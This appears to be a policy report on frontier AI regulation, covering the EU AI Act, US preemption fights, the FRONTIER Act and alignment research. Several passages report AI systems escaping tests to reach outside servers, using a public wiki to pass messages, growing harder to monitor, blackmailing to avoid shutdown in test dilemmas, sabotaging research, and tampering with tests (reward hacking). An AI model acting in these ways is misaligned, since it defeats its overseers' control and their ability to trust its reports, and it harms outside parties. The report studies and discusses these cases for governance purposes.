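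Finally, the provider must protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Under the Code, the defences must work at least against insiders and against outside attackers not backed by a state. They must stay in place until the provider deletes or publishes the weights.

### Who signed, and what signing gains

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first companies to sign the Code, in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the copyright chapter in particular. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

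Signing the Code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission checks whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies must design their own measures and explain why these are good enough. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when setting fines. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects every provider to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in some other way.

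Chatham House accurately describes the Code as "a highly contested and non-binding instrument" that is vulnerable to geopolitical pressure, but readers could wrongly infer that the law is non-binding too. For a model above the threshold, Meta has the same four legal duties as OpenAI, whether or not it signs the Code. Political pressure would have to influence the Commission, which decides how strictly to interpret those duties.

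### What experts wanted from the Code

Uuk and colleagues published their survey in November 2024, just as the first draft of the Code came out. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias and discrimination. They had cut the list from 37 measures after a workshop in California. The ranges below run from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

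| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

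The Code contains versions of the first three. It differs most from the experts' list on the limits, which it lets companies set for themselves. At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible, so technical difficulty is a poor explanation for leaving any of them out.

The survey shows that independent experts broadly supported the main elements of the Code before the companies had finished negotiating over it. It is weaker evidence that the measures work, because respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. Those are the conditions most in doubt. Only 7.9% of the sample, or six people, worked in industry, and the lead author works for a campaigning organisation, the Future of Life Institute.

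### Working out the compute

As a rule of thumb, developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by six. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training process corrects it.

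Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The table compares this model with two invented variants and with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the formula counts only those.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | Above EU line (10²⁵)? | Above California's line (10²⁶)? |
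|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Same size, less data | 200 billion | 8 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Same size, more data | 200 billion | 90 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

A developer that sells the example model in Europe must notify the Commission and carry out all four systemic-risk duties, even if it publishes the weights. In California, the developer has no duties under SB 53 unless it has also trained a model more than five times as large. The same applies to the fifteen or so models that CSIS placed between the two thresholds.

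The developer could avoid the EU's presumption by training on 8 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The model would be somewhat less capable, but it could still cause harm. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the compute that triggers the presumption, yet it matched some of the best American models of its time on many benchmarks. Training methods improve every year, so models trained just below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations keep getting more capable. The threshold also leaves out compute used after training, even though a model can often solve harder problems if it has longer to work on them. The Commission can change the threshold or designate an efficient model individually, which makes the EU's approach more flexible than a fixed threshold. However, officials have to notice a model before they can designate it.

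Wang and colleagues make a more basic objection. They argue that legislators use compute and model size because these are easy to define and measure, but that both are often poor proxies for harm, which depends on what people do with a model. They call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and would instead regulate uses and impacts, with technical proxies used sparingly. Their argument is persuasive for discrimination in hiring, where an employer's decisions matter more than the compute behind the software. It is much less persuasive for loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had put them to a use that a regulator could have governed. For such risks, a crude threshold that selects models for closer examination seems better than none, provided nobody treats models below it as safe.

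### What the Commission has done with its powers

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Commission's powers article by article. The Commission can demand documents and information, test a model or have others test it, and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before issuing an order, it normally holds talks in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

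For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. A developer that expects to dominate a huge market might decide that even a fine of 3% of its revenue is worth paying, but losing the European market would be harder to accept.

On August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. Providers of upper-tier models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The Commission was vague about the recipients, but Cornelißen cites a report that most were companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests as the first use of the new powers.

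The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure that a Claude model under test had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

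In September, a Commission spokesperson warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission has not yet taken any of these steps. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

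A formal case would face a serious legal obstacle because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the law doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that this includes a test that reaches an outsider's servers. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. The Commission may have a better argument if Sol was already on sale in Europe, because OpenAI would then have had a continuing duty to manage its risks and could hardly describe the test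 as work on an unreleased product.

Late reporting is a simpler charge. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Cornelißen notes press reports that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The Commission would not say when it received the report. If the report came weeks late, the Commission could object to the delay, although OpenAI might still invoke the exemption for testing.

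### Staff, money and the digital omnibus

The unit that gained these powers had 36 employees in July, by Stan's count. Two months later, the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The staff have to supervise developers on several continents, and some of these developers release a new model every few months. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same political group as the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

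The small staff matters more because the system relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. A group of European organisations and researchers made this point in an open letter to EU leaders in November, asking for the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute. At present, a company could stay out of the upper tier by understating its training compute, and the AI Office would have few independent ways of finding out. The Office does have some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and began testing both. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

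The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU technology law, has changed less for frontier developers than its critics feared. It mostly delayed the rules for high-risk uses and kept enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. The Yicai article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The omnibus also bans, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

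Employers and banks that use high-risk AI therefore got more time than frontier developers, who got no extension. As a result, developers must already manage bias in their models, but many of the rules for companies that use those models in hiring or lending do not yet apply. This order makes sense if the most serious risks come from the models themselves.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies may apply a European standard everywhere because making separate products costs more, or foreign governments may copy the law. Both happened with the EU's privacy regulation.

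There is good reason to expect the first kind of spread, because a developer trains a frontier model once and serves customers around the world from the same weights. Securing those weights against theft protects them for all customers, and an evaluation of the model is equally valid outside Europe. The leading American companies' decision to sign the Code is consistent with this. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by the middle of 2024, before the Code's first draft, so at least some of the influence ran from the companies to Brussels. A developer can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did when its licence for the Llama 4 models withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU.

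The evidence from American state law is similarly mixed. CSIS found some of the same duties in the state laws and the Code, which might suggest imitation, but none of the three states adopted the EU's powers to designate a smaller model or withdraw a dangerous one. The dates don't prove imitation either, because New York's legislature passed its first bill after three drafts of the Code had been published but a month before the experts finished it. These facts fit CSIS's idea of "coevolution" better than the idea that the EU exported its rules. Colorado's 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems is closer to the EU's approach, but it regulates uses rather than frontier models, and legislators postponed it before it took effect.

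Chatham House goes further and concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". It says this is because Europe has few frontier companies and makes few advanced chips, so other governments suspect it of regulating an industry in which it has little at stake. Countries that might have copied the Act care more about investment and access to technology, which they can get from the United States or China. South Korea is a partial exception. Like the EU Act, its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines duties for high-impact uses with safety duties for the largest models, but sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶, as California does.

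Chatham House is largely right about legislation, but its argument applies less to company conduct, because developers want to keep selling in Europe whatever other governments think of the Act. The investigations the Commission is considering would be a better test of the Act's influence abroad than a count of foreign laws. OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their testing in the United States, so if the Commission forced them to contain their models more securely, Americans would get most of the same protection without Congress passing a law.

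## US federal action after Claude Mythos

Until spring 2026, the federal government's main aim in AI policy was to stop states from regulating AI. But in June, about two months after Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to a closely related model.

### The campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state laws aimed specifically at AI. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". In November 2025 Republicans revived the idea (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not adopt that version either.

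President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to sue states over their AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the funding from a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House published legislative recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

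None of this cancelled a state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires a statute or a regulation that a statute authorises. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue, but a judge has to find that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has objected on these grounds at each step. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. EPIC seems right that neither an order nor a policy statement can preempt state law alone, though a court could accept the administration's argument about a particular law.

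Political pressure may have achieved more than the legal theories. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter about it. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a weaker law based on giving notice, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Colorado's legislators had already delayed the act, so the lawsuits may not be the main reason. But in June ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described states as increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

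### Mythos and voluntary testing

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and restricted its release because the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. A model that easily finds such flaws helps whoever gets access to it first, because a software company can repair them and an attacker can use them to break in.

Senior officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. After Mythos, Bullock writes, they began to talk about balancing innovation and safety, and even considered making developers obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model, much as drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The milder executive order that Trump issued at the start of June called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test before release how well frontier models can attack computer systems.

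The government already had a civilian body for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI, working under its agreement with the company, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attack combining the flaws with another technique worked about half the time, according to OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day.

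Under those agreements, CAISI could test a model only with the developer's permission and could not block a release. It also lacked a firm legal basis, so a commerce secretary could reorganise or abolish it. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

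### The export directive of June 12

On June 12, less than two weeks after the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Officials were worried about a vulnerability, but people disagreed about how serious it was.

Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A ban on foreign nationals can therefore cover a French student in Boston as well as a bank in Paris. A company that sells access over the internet can't easily check every user's nationality, and Bullock concludes that the directive in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from all public users, including Americans.

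The legal basis was doubtful. Export controls were designed for goods, software and technical information that pass from one party to another, but Fable's customers received only answers, never the weights. The Biden administration had written an export rule for the weights of advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it four months later. Bullock calls the powers the government used "potentially legally questionable" and objects that Anthropic had no due process. He takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but he criticizes the government for being caught by surprise and improvising a licensing system in a few days.

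The episode showed users abroad that one American department could cut off a tool they relied on without consulting their governments. Foreign companies lost a model that could have found flaws in their software, while attackers using other models kept theirs. The cut-off did not last. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, and by November Anthropic was offering a newer model, Fable 5.2, to the public. But Congress had not changed the law, so the government could try to cut off access again.

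### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, eight days before the directive, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a possible replacement for this improvisation, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had persuaded her. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the need for greater uniformity as one of the sponsors' reasons.

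The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *The Great American AI Act* (2026) has 45 sections and covers even the liquid cooling of computers. Its transparency rules would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and to tell the government about serious incidents. Some of the wording comes almost verbatim from California's SB 53, but the Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for the documents. Bullock thinks this would fix a weakness of SB 53, which xAI complies with by publishing a framework that describes its practices only cursorily.

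The draft would also create a system of audits in which independent verification organisations, licensed by CAISI, would regularly judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate. Bullock expects auditors under the Illinois law to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. CAISI could counter this by writing rules on conflicts of interest, setting minimum requirements for audits and revoking licences.

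To do all this, CAISI would become something close to a regulator. The draft would move it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no regulatory role, and authorise $100 million a year for it. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

Bullock judged this the best publicly proposed federal framework for frontier AI, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was so broad. He also found two gaps in its federal rules. The draft protected employees who reported a violation of the law, but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal. It also penalised developers for failing to hire an auditor, without clearly penalising those that ignored the auditor's advice. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix both gaps.

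### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors, two from each party, introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The bill's financial tests cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
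|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| **Large** | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register; report on the risks of internal models |
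| **Very large** | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The spending test catches some companies that the state laws treat leniently. A developer that earned $60 million in three years and spent $3 billion would count as a large developer under this bill, but not in California, New York or Illinois, where the laws require more than $500 million in revenue in a single year. The official in charge could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so an efficient model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would stay outside the law however dangerous it was. The European Commission could designate such a model.

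The yearly audit for large developers closely resembles the one in Illinois and checks whether a company follows its own framework. The assessment for very large developers evaluates whether the framework and the precautions are good enough. The verification organisation must report at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the organisation has another seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate.

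"Adequate" means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $500 billion and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model would pass with a 1% risk of catastrophe, which has an expected cost of $100 billion, but fail with a 10% risk, which has an expected cost of $1 trillion. Nobody can estimate these quantities well. A developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could also use the test to justify a very large risk to people who never agreed to it.

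The bill only partly closes the enforcement gap that Bullock found in the draft. It requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but its list of punishable violations covers failures to hire a verification organisation, give it access and file reports. A developer that filed every report on time and rejected every recommendation might face no penalty. The verification organisations would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Immunity may attract firms to a risky business, but it also removes one of the few reasons for a lenient assessor to be careful, leaving the threat of losing its licence as the main one.

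The bill's incident rules are clearly better than California's. "Loss of control" of a model counts as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours. The bill doesn't define the phrase, though, so a developer could argue that an escape from a test doesn't qualify. A violation, such as a late report, can cost $1 million for each day it continues.

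### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 of the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The June draft did not include this power. The definition of catastrophic risk closely follows those in the state laws.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show that the evidence supports the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Courts could overturn a final order, but until one was issued they could review the provisional order only on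 constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose a product for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

Even so, this is far more protection than Anthropic had in June. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so another export directive issued on that ground would be unenforceable. An administration could try to avoid this limit by citing another reason, such as espionage.

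Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million over the 90 days of a final order, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unlike the fines under the state laws, this fine would punish a developer for continuing with a model that the government had judged too dangerous, so it is much closer to the penalty on racing that can change a prisoner's dilemma. But it would apply only to emergencies, and the secretary would not have to act. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the current secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, although his department issued the June directive.

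The bill differs from the draft in these main respects:

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator** | CAISI and the Commerce Department | New under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| **Funding** | $100 million a year for CAISI | None, apart from registration fees |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Emergency suspension of a model** | No | Yes |
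| **Whistleblower protection** | Limited | None |
| **State laws preempted** | Those on developing AI models | Those on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| **Length of preemption** | Three years | Permanent |

The lack of money is a serious weakness. A new office would have 180 days to write minimum standards for frameworks and a licensing system for an industry that barely exists. If Congress also passed Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI, the money and expertise could be in one part of the department and the legal powers in another.

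### The case for and against preemption

Supporters of preemption first cite the cost of complying with many different laws. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised it for offering uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork". The cost is real for AI in general but small for frontier safety, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar. A better argument is that it is undemocratic to let the strictest large state set the terms for everyone, since voters in Texas, for example, have no say in who governs California.

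The need for federal expertise is a stronger argument. Bullock reasons that AI may threaten national security within ten years, possibly within two, and that only the federal government could handle the complicated regulation this would require. Building a competent agency takes years, so Congress should start now. New York's financial regulator is unlikely to write technical rules for Californian software companies as well as the Commerce Department could, and Illinois did not explicitly give its officials power to write rules for auditors.

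This argument supports a federal regulator but not preemption. The Commerce Department could hire experts, license auditors and set standards while the state laws stayed in force. Republican votes depend on preemption, and the industry's support may too. That may be a good reason to accept some preemption, but its supporters should defend it as a political compromise.

Only California's law is in force so far, and there is little evidence yet of its effect on safety, so opponents overstate their case when they say that Congress would be exchanging laws that work for an untested federal system. Bullock worries mainly about laws that states have not yet passed. He expects the dangers to become harder to deny as models improve, and states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. States have found it much easier than Congress to legislate on AI,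 so a moderate federal law that blocked them could keep the rules of 2026 in place long after they had become inadequate.

The scope of preemption matters as much as its duration. The sponsors of the June draft might have meant to displace only the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock would consider that "a very reasonable compromise", but he doubts that judges would read the text so narrowly. They might consider what a state law does in practice rather than what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of meat from animals slaughtered in ways it disapproved of. The Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law did not allow the state to do.

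By the same logic, a state law on chatbots for children might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by changing how it trains the model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports, citing Trahan's office, that the draft would also have overridden a Californian law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Preemption this broad led people with no particular interest in frontier models, such as child safety advocates, to oppose the draft. Some safety groups were also unhappy. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted one that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

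The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this. It lists three subjects on which states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and expressly preserves laws that protect children, laws that apply to everyone and rules for companies that use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets of this preemption. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, told Capitol Releases that the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence. Bullock had written that narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would make a similar bill "an excellent first step", and the FRONTIER Act has both.

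The preemption still has problems. It has no end date, so Congress would have to act again to give states their powers back. A judge could also read the word "new" as leaving existing laws alone, despite the sponsors' stated intention. Read literally, the text would even let a state require the ability to shut a model down, a heavier duty than the ones it could no longer impose, because that ability is not on the list of forbidden subjects.

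Another defect is that the bill's preemption would begin before its federal duties. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the preemption would begin that day, and if it covers existing laws, California could no longer require large developers to publish and follow a framework. The federal requirement to do so would not begin until March 1, 2028. The federal system for incident reports could take until late August 2027 to open, and the first outside assessments would come later still. The bill also would not restore the state laws if a court struck down the federal duties. Delaying the preemption until each federal duty takes effect, and ending it if that duty is struck down, would solve both problems with little added burden on the companies.

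On November 19 Trahan published a new summary calling for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less. States would remain free to respond to new dangers, but companies would lose much of the uniformity they want. Somebody would also have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state law that required incident reports within 24 hours, but only after a death, would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act in one respect and laxer in another.

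### Who should be able to block a release

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block the release of dangerous models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader case for regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The law Anthropic had proposed a year earlier was mainly about transparency. By September, Senate negotiators were considering giving the government a similar power to block models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

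The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that mandatory testing means little under a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so how well the rule worked would depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute adds that with roughly five frontier companies, government assessments might be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* likewise proposes that the government assess models first and gradually hand the work over if a healthy private market develops. Starting with government assessments looks more practical than the FRONTIER Act's approach, which depends on licensed private firms from the start.

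Critics suspect that leading companies want such rules to hold back competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. A company with billions in revenue can afford a large compliance department, while a smaller rival might run out of money waiting for approval. A government could also use the power to punish a company it disliked, and the June directive led to much speculation about the administration's motives.

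The charge has some merit against a licensing system that covers every model, but much less against the FRONTIER Act, whose heavier duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion. The power to suspend models would also fall mainly on the companies with the most capable ones, as it did on Anthropic with Fable. Publishers of open weights have a better reason to worry, because they can't withdraw a model after release, so officials may be stricter with them beforehand. Anthropic may well gain commercially from some of its proposals, but that doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Legislators can reduce that advantage by keeping the thresholds high, setting short deadlines and letting courts review refusals.

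### Prospects in Congress

The House sent H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in early September. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) mentioned dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, so H.R. 9925 had many competitors. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. H.R. 9925 was still being rewritten at the end of November.

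Bills lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) argues that the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The new majority is more likely to accept Trahan's floor than the permanent preemption in the July text. The bill would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and he has spent a year trying to get rid of the state laws that a floor would protect.

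## Safety research as a response

Researchers can make frontier models safer without waiting for Congress or the European Commission. Once somebody publishes a better training method, any developer can adopt it, including one in a country that would never sign a treaty. To count as a policy response, a method has to make models reliably safe across laboratories, even in situations that nobody tested. Outsiders have to be able to confirm this, because governments and competitors have little reason to trust a company's own assurance. The method also has to be efficient enough for developers to adopt (Christiano's rough target was a safe system with 90% of the efficiency of an unsafe one), and it has to be ready before models can do catastrophic damage. Research in 2026 did well at keeping safety methods efficient but much worse at giving outsiders ways to confirm that they work.

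### Training, interpretability and evaluation

A newly trained language model mostly continues text plausibly. Alignment training turns it into an assistant that behaves as its developer intends. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score only approximates what the developer wants. A model that earns points for passing software tests, for example, may learn to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the software, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

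Interpretability is the study of the calculations inside a model. A developer has all the weights, but nobody can tell from those billions of numbers why the model gave a particular answer. If researchers could reliably detect attempted deception in the model's calculations, they would depend less on watching its behaviour.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a network or planning the synthesis of a virus. They help the developer decide which safeguards the model needs, though they do not make it safer themselves. They can also be reassuring, since a model that cannot do something dangerous won't do it, however badly aligned it is. Alignment evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice.

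### Teaching a model the reasons

In 2025 Anthropic found that its own and its competitors' models sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one, a model learns from a company's emails that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models responded with blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

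| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice in the last row resembles the test least. For instance, a user asks whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI only has to answer thoughtfully. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time. The quality of the reasoning apparently mattered more than the good behaviour itself.

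Another experiment used invented documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about hostile machines, in situations its safety training didn't cover.

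Training a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in a separate automated audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Such training can be worse than none, because most of the problem remains but the test no longer reveals it.

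The successful method adds little to the cost of training. Its three million tokens are a five-millionth of the text used to train the 200-billion-parameter example model in the section on the EU, and the finished model costs no more to run. The method's reliability is less clear. Most of the experiments used two older models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their techniques would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, since *Teaching Claude Why* concentrates on the methods that worked best.

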